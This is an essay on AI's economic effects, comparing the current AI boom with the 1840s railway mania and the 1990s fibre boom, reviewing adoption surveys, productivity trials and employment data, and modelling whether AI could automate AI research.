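In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973. It grew by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, while offices filled with computers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

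David considered three possible explanations. The statistics didn't capture the gains, sellers had exaggerated what computers could do, or the gains were real but would come late. He favoured the last, though he gave the others some weight. He calculated that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the economy about as far as electric motors had spread through factories around 1900. He also described how an office could buy computers and gain little, because typing a letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to call when the machine failed, and these extra chores could use up the time saved.

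Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled these late gains in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Firms adopting a new technology must invest in reorganisation and retraining, but national statistics mostly do not count this as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 staff produces $10 million a year and moves ten of them to redesigning its work. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten have built a valuable new process. When they return and the new process lifts output to $11 million, statisticians record a 22% rise and attribute none of it to the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

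For a single type of equipment, the error in measured productivity growth is

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

Here *m* is the total value a firm creates for each dollar it visibly invests, and *s* is visible investment as a share of output. The last term is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. If every dollar of software comes with two dollars of hidden reorganisation, *m* is 3. If software investment is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year while the stock grows by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, they overstate productivity growth.

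This hidden investment can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that, after adjusting for such investment in software and computer hardware, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They also asked whether AI could explain the slow growth of the 2010s. For AI to explain it in 2017 alone, firms would have had to spend 2.7 to 4.1 times as much on hidden investment as on visible AI. They thought this plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller.

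Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden investment from the stock market. If investors value a firm at $30 billion and it has $10 billion of recorded assets, the researchers attribute much of the difference to processes and skills that the accounts leave out. In a bubble, the same $20 billion gap could simply reflect investors' enthusiasm. The J-curve therefore can't justify high prices for AI shares, because the estimate assumes that share prices are roughly correct. The dip is also ambiguous while it lasts, because investment in a useless technology would lower measured productivity too.

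Only the later rise separates the two, and economists disagree about whether it has begun. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most industrial firms that adopted AI early suffered disruption first and improved later. Brynjolfsson said in February 2026 that the American economy was entering its "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The Decoder noted that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve productivity measure that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, and it grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. That is a strong reason to doubt that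 the rise has begun, though one year of such data is noisy.

### The railway mania of the 1840s

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the approvals show how enthusiasm for railways grew. Parliament approved 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) calls the episode by many measures the greatest technology mania in history. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. This spending was about 7% of GDP and half of all investment in the economy, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. By comparison, the roughly $400 billion that four technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2025 was about 1.3% of American GDP.

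Odlyzko's 2010 manuscript puts the mania as a whole at more than a quarter of a year's GDP, equivalent to about $4 trillion in the American economy of 2010. Odlyzko's later work puts it at 15 to 20%. Both figures are far above anything in the telecom boom.

Railway promoters estimated a line's revenue by hiring "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving along the route. Their forecasts had been remarkably accurate in the 1830s. But the method treated each line by itself, and by the 1840s many new lines were competing for the same passengers. Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing there would be too little traffic to pay for so large a network, and ignored them until the lines opened. AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of forecasting separately. If three of them each plan to win half the market, each plan may look reasonable by itself,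 but they can't all succeed.

Share prices slid for years. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had cost £50 when new and risen to £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20. Shares in the London and North Western, a stronger company, were down about 55% from their peak. Nearly all the money had come from private individuals, many of them new to shares, so the losses fell on middle- and upper-class families.

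Railway construction continued long after the enthusiasm had gone. In 1850 Parliament approved only 8 miles of new line, yet companies still spent more on building than in any year before 1845. They had put so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them. High capital spending late in a boom is therefore weak evidence that the builders still expect good returns.

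Britain kept the railways that investors had funded. Companies eventually built about 6,200 miles of the lines that Parliament had approved between 1844 and 1846, more than half the length of Britain's present network. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the age but wrote that "commercially" they were "great failures".

The previous railway mania, in the mid-1830s, had ended differently. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes it as wildly speculative and, relative to the economy, about half the size of the 1840s mania. Its shares also crashed, but a few years later the lines were busy and investors had made good money, so people concluded that the market had panicked too soon. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to this experience, which must also have made sceptics harder to believe.

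These two booms involved the same technology in the same country, within ten years of each other, and looked alike to the people involved. A crash partway through did not show whether the investment was sound. The booms differed in how much line the companies built relative to the traffic.

Economists disagree about how much of this investors could have known. Wang and Chen point to a model in which shares in a new technology rise and fall like a bubble just because investors are learning how productive it is. On that account, people who bought at the top made a reasonable bet and lost. Odlyzko's case against this is strong for the 1840s because the figures on demand were public. It is harder to make for AI because demand in 2030 can't be measured yet.

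Britain had another railway boom in the 1860s. About as much money was invested as in the boom of the 1840s, though it was a smaller share of the economy. The economist William Newmarch blamed the crash of 1866 mainly on unsound financing by railway companies and the contractors who built their lines. Contractors often accepted a railway's shares or bonds as payment and borrowed against them, an early form of circular financing.

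### The fibre boom of 1996 to 2002

A 1996 law opened American telecommunications to more competition, and new companies raced to lay long-distance fibre-optic cable. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new American long-haul networks at about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's GDP. European phone companies spent a similar sum on licences for mobile internet, but that money went to governments and did not pay for any construction.

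Telecom demand forecasts were wrong by a much larger factor than railway forecasts in the 1840s. In May 2000 Mike O'Dell of the telecom company WorldCom said that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, and predicted that it would grow another million times or more within five years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which would multiply it by 32 in five years. O'Dell's statement about past growth was hype in the strict sense, a claim about existing traffic that anyone with the data could have checked, and rival builders planned their networks around it.

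Capacity also grew faster than the builders intended. Digging accounts for most of the cost of laying a cable, so companies laid many more fibres than they needed at first. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send dozens of signals down a single fibre, each in a different colour of light, which multiplied the capacity of existing cables. Prices collapsed, and in 2002 most of the fibre in the ground was unused. More efficient AI models could similarly leave data centres with spare capacity, unless lower prices bring in enough new use to fill them.

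The Nasdaq index, which included many technology and telecom companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom's shares fell from more than $60 in 1999 to less than $1 in mid-2002, when the company admitted to accounting fraud and filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Lenders lost heavily, as did equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent customers the money to buy their products. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea and overland cables, went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million.

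An owner who pays that little can sell capacity cheaply and still make a profit. Cables laid during the boom later carried broadband, streamed video and cloud computing. American productivity growth stayed strong until about 2004, well after the crash. An investor who correctly predicted in 1999 that the internet would transform business could still have lost almost everything by buying WorldCom shares.

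### Carlota Perez and the stages of a technological revolution

The economist Carlota Perez described a general pattern in such episodes in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. In the first half, which she calls installation, investors chasing quick gains put money into the new technology and fund its infrastructure. This ends in a financial frenzy and a crash. Governments then change the rules, and long-term investors replace speculators. In the second half, which she calls deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy and the gains reach more people.

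The theory is appealing when applied to AI because it allows for both a bust and a later transformation. Perez also argues that frenzies may be useful because cautious investors would never have paid for so much track or cable so early.

People can usually identify the stages only afterwards. After the crash of 2000, deployment of the internet seemed about to begin. But after the financial crisis of 2008, Perez argued that the two crashes were parts of one long turning point. She may be right, but a theory that allows a turning point to last that long gives investors very little to act on. AI is even harder to place, because the theory does not determine whether it belongs to the computer revolution that Perez dates from 1971 or starts a new one. If it belongs to the computer revolution, it should be part of a calm deployment, but if it starts a new one, a frenzy and a crash lie ahead.

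British railways only partly fit Perez's pattern of speculative frenzy followed by deployment. The mania of the 1840s looks like the frenzy, and the prosperity of the 1850s like the deployment. But investors in the 1830s boom made money, and another boom came in the 1860s, when speculation should have been over under her pattern. The pattern is best treated as one possible course of events.

### Is AI spreading faster?

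*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares how far four technologies had spread at work, counting the years from each one's first usable product.

| Technology | Year zero | What the share measures | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896, power line from Niagara Falls | Factory power from electric motors | About 10% after 8 years |
| Personal computer | 1977, Apple II and rivals | Workers using a computer at work | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
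| Internet | 1995, commercial internet | Workers using the internet at work | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019, GPT-2 | Workers using it for their job | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

Measured this way, AI has spread much faster than the personal computer and about as fast as the internet. But the comparison depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 2019 makes AI look slow, because hardly anyone used GPT-2, an OpenAI model that wrote passable paragraphs, at work. The Apple II, by contrast, was a product that people bought in shops.

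Esposito and Zhang also date each technology from the product that set a mass standard, which they take to be the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Counting from those, AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years, whereas computers had reached 25% after three years and 37% after eight. Counting from the scientific breakthrough, which they place in 1971 for the microprocessor and 2012 for AI, computers had reached 25% of workers after about 13 years and AI 45%. AI is ahead of the computer from all three starting dates. It is level with the internet if the count starts with GPT-2 and well ahead if it starts with ChatGPT.

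This counts against any claim that people are taking up AI at the pace of earlier machines. It is much weaker evidence about how long firms will take to adapt, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, while the electricity row measures how much of the work electric motors did.

Internet use at work rose from 26% of workers in 2000 to 42% in 2001, one of the fastest increases in the comparison. Even so, fibre companies were already going bankrupt, because they had built for far faster growth.

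### Short-lived chips and rich builders

Railways and fibre could remain useful until demand arrived. Trains still run through Victorian cuttings, and a cable laid in 1999 could sit unused for ten years and then work well with new equipment at each end. A chip loses most of its value far sooner, because it wears out or because newer chips do the same work for less. If demand arrives five years late, a cable that lasts 25 years can still earn money for 20 years, but a chip with a useful life of five years can no longer earn any. Someone who buys a bankrupt AI company's chips would therefore get much less than the buyer of Global Crossing did. The useful life of AI chips has to be measured, and it matters more here than it did for track.

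Surplus track depressed railway profits for decades because it stayed in place. AI chips have shorter lives, so if AI companies overbuild and then stop buying them, much of the surplus will be obsolete within a few years and prices could recover sooner. That would help surviving companies more than whoever paid for the first round of building.

The largest hyperscalers also entered the AI boom as some of the most profitable companies in the world, and could write off a great many chips and stay solvent. Most railway companies of the 1840s, by contrast, were new and depended on their shareholders for cash, and Global Crossing had no older business to support it. The hyperscalers' profits offer less protection to lenders who have financed specialist data-centre developers or model companies, which look more like the fibre entrants of the 1990s. A hyperscaler would have to honour its existing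 leases with these firms but would not have to sign new ones.

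## What surveys, field studies and national statistics show about adoption

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% worked at firms that used AI. Allen (2026) compared these estimates for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. They differ partly because they count different things. None of them measures how much of the work AI does or whether any firm has reorganised around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

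### Why the adoption rates differ

The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets around 20,000 replies. From September 2023 it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes had risen from 3.7% to 10% by October 2025. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could now say yes, and the rate jumped to 17%. According to Esposito and Zhang, it reached 24% by October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of about 41% over the latest six surveys for firms with at least 250 employees.

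A chart running from 3.7% to 24% would combine answers to two different questions, and the bureau now asks a third. Since 19 October 2026, following a presidential order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms didn't know whether they used it, up from the 10 or 11% that Allen gives for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

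The 41% figure is based on workers' own reports. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask a nationally representative online sample of employed adults aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" By the second quarter of 2026, 45% said yes. In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 employees a similar question, and half said they used AI at work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). That half includes people who used it only a few times a year.

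The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey that asks senior executives about their own firms and weights each firm by its number of employees. The weighting matters because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and don't use AI, while a tenth firm has 910 employees, 400 of whom use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

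Allen seems too generous in thinking that such differences in what each survey counts, and in which firms it reaches, probably explain most of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own answers by employment and gets 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two firm surveys. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency, while Census respondents may think the bureau is asking only about substantial use.

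The Census figure also looks low compared with what workers report. It puts only 32% of employees at firms that use AI, while 41% of workers say they use it. Both figures can be right only if many workers use AI at firms that report no use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* did find workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it.

Commercial surveys give even higher figures. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) explains that Ramp, a business payments company, counts any customer that paid for an AI product during the month. The consultancy McKinsey counts people who say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, and 36% of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

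| Source | Who answers | What counts | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 20,000 US firms per round | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 24%, October 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI for the job | 45%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup | 23,717 US employees | Use at least a few times a year | 50%, February 2026 |
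| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives at US firms | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| Ramp | Its own US business customers | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |

Despite its faults, the Census figure is the best available measure of how far AI has spread among ordinary businesses. An investor might reasonably care more about large firms, which have more to spend.

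### From trying AI to depending on it

In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Gallup's figure for daily use was 13%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

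*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the American figures down by occupation and task. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The drop is steeper for tasks. More than 40% of tasks have at least a fifth of the people who do them using AI, but less than 3% have at least half. Almost every occupation has some AI users, but very few tasks are usually done with AI.

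To estimate the benefit, Bick and colleagues ask users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In their time-savings series, the hours saved equal 1.6% of all American work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, the increase in time saved would have added about half a percentage point to output per hour over that year. Some will have taken longer breaks instead. The estimate also depends on users knowing how long a task would have taken without AI, which they may not.

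Firms have changed their operations even less than these figures might suggest. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms using AI had put it into three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist people with tasks.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of uses involved automation. Appel and colleagues also found signs that complex uses depended on giving the model the right background information, so some firms may first have to reorganise their data at considerable cost.

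These figures describe conversations with one company's product, so they count heavy users many times and leave out non-users. Anthropic uses Claude to classify the conversations, and Anthropic (2026) added Claude's estimates of how complex each task was and how well Claude did it. The index is good evidence that delegation is growing among people who already use AI, but it can't show how many firms delegate work to AI.

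### Trials with and without AI

A trial doesn't rely on people's guesses about how much time they saved. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool to different agents at different times. The tool suggested replies while they chatted with customers. With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

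Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled three experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed company. The employers gave a random group an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed, and that group completed 26% more tasks. The estimate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

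This trial is weak evidence about current tools, since the models are nearly two years old and the developers knew their code unusually well. But it is still a strong reason to distrust self-reported time savings, including the 2.2% above. Those estimates could be too high or too low, because some people also use AI for work they would otherwise never have attempted.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers who had returned from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because AI adoption had made it hard to find a comparison group: many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the true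 gain was probably larger.

### Software engineering as a test case

Software should be the first industry to show large effects, because developers adopted AI early, need no licence to use it, and can test much of its output automatically. Coding made up 36% of the Claude conversations that Appel and colleagues studied. Within eight months, the share devoted to writing new code doubled to 8.6%, while the share devoted to fixing errors fell.

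In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that coding is "maybe one-third" of a software engineer's work. This estimate is rough, so the ceiling it implies for productivity is rough too. The 26% increase in completed tasks in the trial by Cui and colleagues is at least compatible with it. If coding is a third of the job and nothing else changes, that increase requires coding to become about 2.6 times as fast, which is plausible.

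Narayanan adds that deciding what to build and delivering it may take longer as coding gets faster, because someone has to understand the extra code well enough to take responsibility for it. If a project has 10 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, and AI cuts the coding to one hour, the engineer works 1.4 times as fast. If reviewing the AI's code adds four hours, that falls to 1.2 times. Similarly, METR's developers in 2025 accepted less than half of the code that AI produced and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest.

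This reasoning is weakest where AI can also do the checking. Narayanan's estimate describes the work before coding agents, so researchers need to keep measuring how engineers divide their time.

Employment in the software industry is harder to interpret. Narayanan and his co-authors looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off engineers and found that all of them were under financial pressure for other reasons. He also points out that software employment has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since the days of machine code, even though each generation of tools made programmers far more productive. This growth is weak evidence about the next decade, because the industry started from almost nothing. Esposito and Zhang note that American payrolls in computer systems design have declined since late 2022, but the decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared, before coding agents existed.

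### Accuracy and reliability

People who deploy AI agents most often name reliability as their main concern. Narayanan's team at Princeton therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. On two benchmarks, accuracy rose sharply across models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

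The reliability measure combined 10 to 12 statistics, covering whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether small changes in its surroundings disrupt it, whether it can tell that it has failed, and how much damage its failures do. An agent that deletes a company's database scores badly on damage even if it rarely fails.

Two agents with 70% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. For example, an insurer might handle ten kinds of claim, with 100 of each a day. One agent always fails on the same three kinds. The insurer soon notices, gives those claims to its staff and lets the agent handle the other 700 alone. A second agent fails at random on 30% of claims of every kind. It also makes 300 mistakes a day, but any claim could contain one, so staff have to check all 1,000. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between the two agents.

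Random failures also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each of five steps right 70% of the time completes the whole job correctly only 17% of the time.

Narayanan calls the second agent, which fails at random, "pretty useless" for deployment, but its usefulness depends on how easily its answers can be checked. If the task is to write a program that must pass a test, a computer can reject each wrong answer and the agent can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 99.8%. The consistent agent would fail on the same tasks however often it tried. Random failure is therefore a minor problem in much of programming but a serious one in open-ended work such as legal advice, where a person has to judge every answer. This may be one reason software engineers adopted agents before most other professionals.

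The five to ten points are also hard to interpret without knowing the starting level. An improvement from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the failures, while one from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth. Because the measure combines different qualities, an agent could improve a lot on one that matters to a particular firm while its overall score barely changes.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision. This supports the case for slow diffusion. But if firms hold back because agents are unreliable, the delay comes partly from the technology, as Dwarkesh Patel argues, and not only from slow organisations. In that case, a more reliable model could speed up adoption quite suddenly.

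### Pay and employment

Few firms report that AI has changed their total employment. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26 about AI's effect over the previous six months, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The shares had been nearly the same two years earlier. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. After controlling for those two factors, it found no clear link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that large effects come with reorganisation.

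Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked AI users' survey answers to official Danish records of pay and hours. Esposito and Zhang report that the study could rule out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after adoption. This is some of the best evidence available because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what AI has done.

AI may already be reducing employment among young Americans. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The decline was concentrated where AI takes over tasks. The workforce-data company Revelio Labs repeated the analysis with online profiles and put the gap at 20% by August 2026. This result and the Danish one could both be right, even apart from differences between the two countries.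 A comparison of employed people who do and don't use AI leaves out graduates whom no firm hires, and a firm that leaves a junior post empty might tell the Census Bureau that AI had changed nothing.

Job postings have shifted too. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia of nearly all American postings from 2019 to March 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for routine work that is easy to automate fell by 13%, and postings for analytical, technical and creative work rose by 20%. Revelio Labs found that by August 2026 postings in the occupations most exposed to AI were 29% below those in the least exposed. It also found that firms using AI were adding staff faster than other firms. Postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, because firms also recruit through referrals and internal moves.

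AI is unlikely to explain the earliest part of these declines, because in September 2023 fewer than 4% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree are at least as plausible explanations for that year. AI could well account for a growing part of the declines since then, particularly among young people, but these comparisons can't fully separate its effect from other causes.

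### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

US output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth is faster than the 1.4% average of the decade before 2025, but at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were speeding up productivity growth, the rate should have risen as more people used the tools.

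Spending on data centres raises GDP even if nobody uses them. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that American investment in computing equipment and software grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of the money went abroad, because factories in Asia make most of the chips and servers. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $70 billion of that pays for imports, American GDP rises by $30 billion.

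Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that the AI investment boom raised American demand more than American output. They left out any effect of AI use on productivity because, in January 2026, they thought it was too early to measure that effect reliably.

Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that once data centres open, their sales of computing services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has, provided that prices and use stay at current levels. Sales to households and foreigners count in full, but statisticians subtract what American businesses buy from those businesses' own contribution to GDP. If an accounting firm pays $1 million for AI and its sales and staff stay the same, the AI company's contribution rises by $1 million, the accounting firm's falls by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the accountants produce more, or if some of them leave and produce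 something elsewhere.

Businesses can therefore spend heavily on AI while its use produces very little growth. If so, investors in AI companies could do well for a time, but those companies' customers would have little reason to keep paying.

### Slow diffusion or an early J-curve

Most of these findings fit two explanations. One is that AI is diffusing slowly, and output and employment have hardly changed because few firms have reorganised. The other is that the economy is early in a productivity J-curve, in which firms are already reorganising, at a cost that official statistics mostly leave out, and the gains will come later. Both explanations would predict the result of Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

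Esposito and Zhang show that payroll data can reveal little about AI's effect on employment at this stage. In their model, a sudden 50% improvement in AI's efficiency cuts the hours that employers pay for by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent, which is too little to detect. They compared 72 American industries up to early 2026 and found that those more exposed to language models had not lost clearly more jobs. This counts against a sudden shock of that size, but it doesn't distinguish a gradual improvement from no effect on employment at all.

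Weak statistics alone don't establish the J-curve explanation, which also requires firms to be investing heavily in reorganisation now. That looks doubtful for most firms, since two thirds of those using AI use it only to assist people with existing tasks. It is more believable for large firms in finance, information and professional services, where more than half of the very largest use AI. Slow diffusion among small firms and an early J-curve among large ones could easily be happening together.

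On average, the executives predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Although the effects of AI on their business are harder to predict, firms have become fairly good at predicting whether they will use it. TechInformed (2026) reports that in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

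If the 1.4% gain held across the American economy, it would be worth slightly more each year than the 1.3% of GDP that four technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2025. But AI companies would collect only part of the gain.

Evidence of AI's effects may appear in new firms before it appears in payrolls. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20% more business formation in industries where AI helps most with the work of starting a company. So far, new establishments in the industries most exposed to AI have not created more jobs than others in their sector. If those start-ups begin to hire and take customers from older firms, AI's effects could arrive well before most established firms have reorganised.

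## Whether AI can automate AI research

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the main way the normal technology thesis could fail, because it might remove two causes of delay at once. First, agents are unreliable and models can't pick up tacit knowledge, which holds back adoption today. Automated researchers might fix both problems within months. Second, other organisations take time to reorganise, but AI companies don't have to wait for them, because all four of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages can happen inside one firm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company can put better software straight back into its research, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote the paper.

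METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for research that runs without humans or for growth that is faster than exponential. The first kind of feedback already exists, since programmers at AI companies use AI. It challenges the normal-technology thesis only if it is strong enough to keep speeding up progress even when a company adds no researchers or chips.

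### When self-improvement accelerates and when it fizzles out

Economists model the feedback with two quantities. *A* is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much a given stock of chips can do, and *R* is research effort. With *c* as a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because doubling *A* doubles the research that the same chips can supply. The growth rate then becomes proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>.

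Growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 23%, and after ten doublings progress is eight times as fast. If β is 1.0 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%, and after ten doublings progress is half as fast, even though AI is doing all the research. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

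Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data from a period when people did the research, so they may not apply when machines do it.

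The simple model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that it implies some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative model, research consists of many different tasks, and AI has to learn to do more of them while using less computing power for each. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Expanding only the range of tasks means dividing a fixed stock of chips among more of them. For example, a company that can run 1,000 AI workers has 100 for each of ten tasks but only ten for each of a hundred.

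Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. No simulation in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, so the 49% is not a forecast. Including this need could only make an explosion less likely.

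Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and assume that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. In past data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must in turn triple research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% needed.

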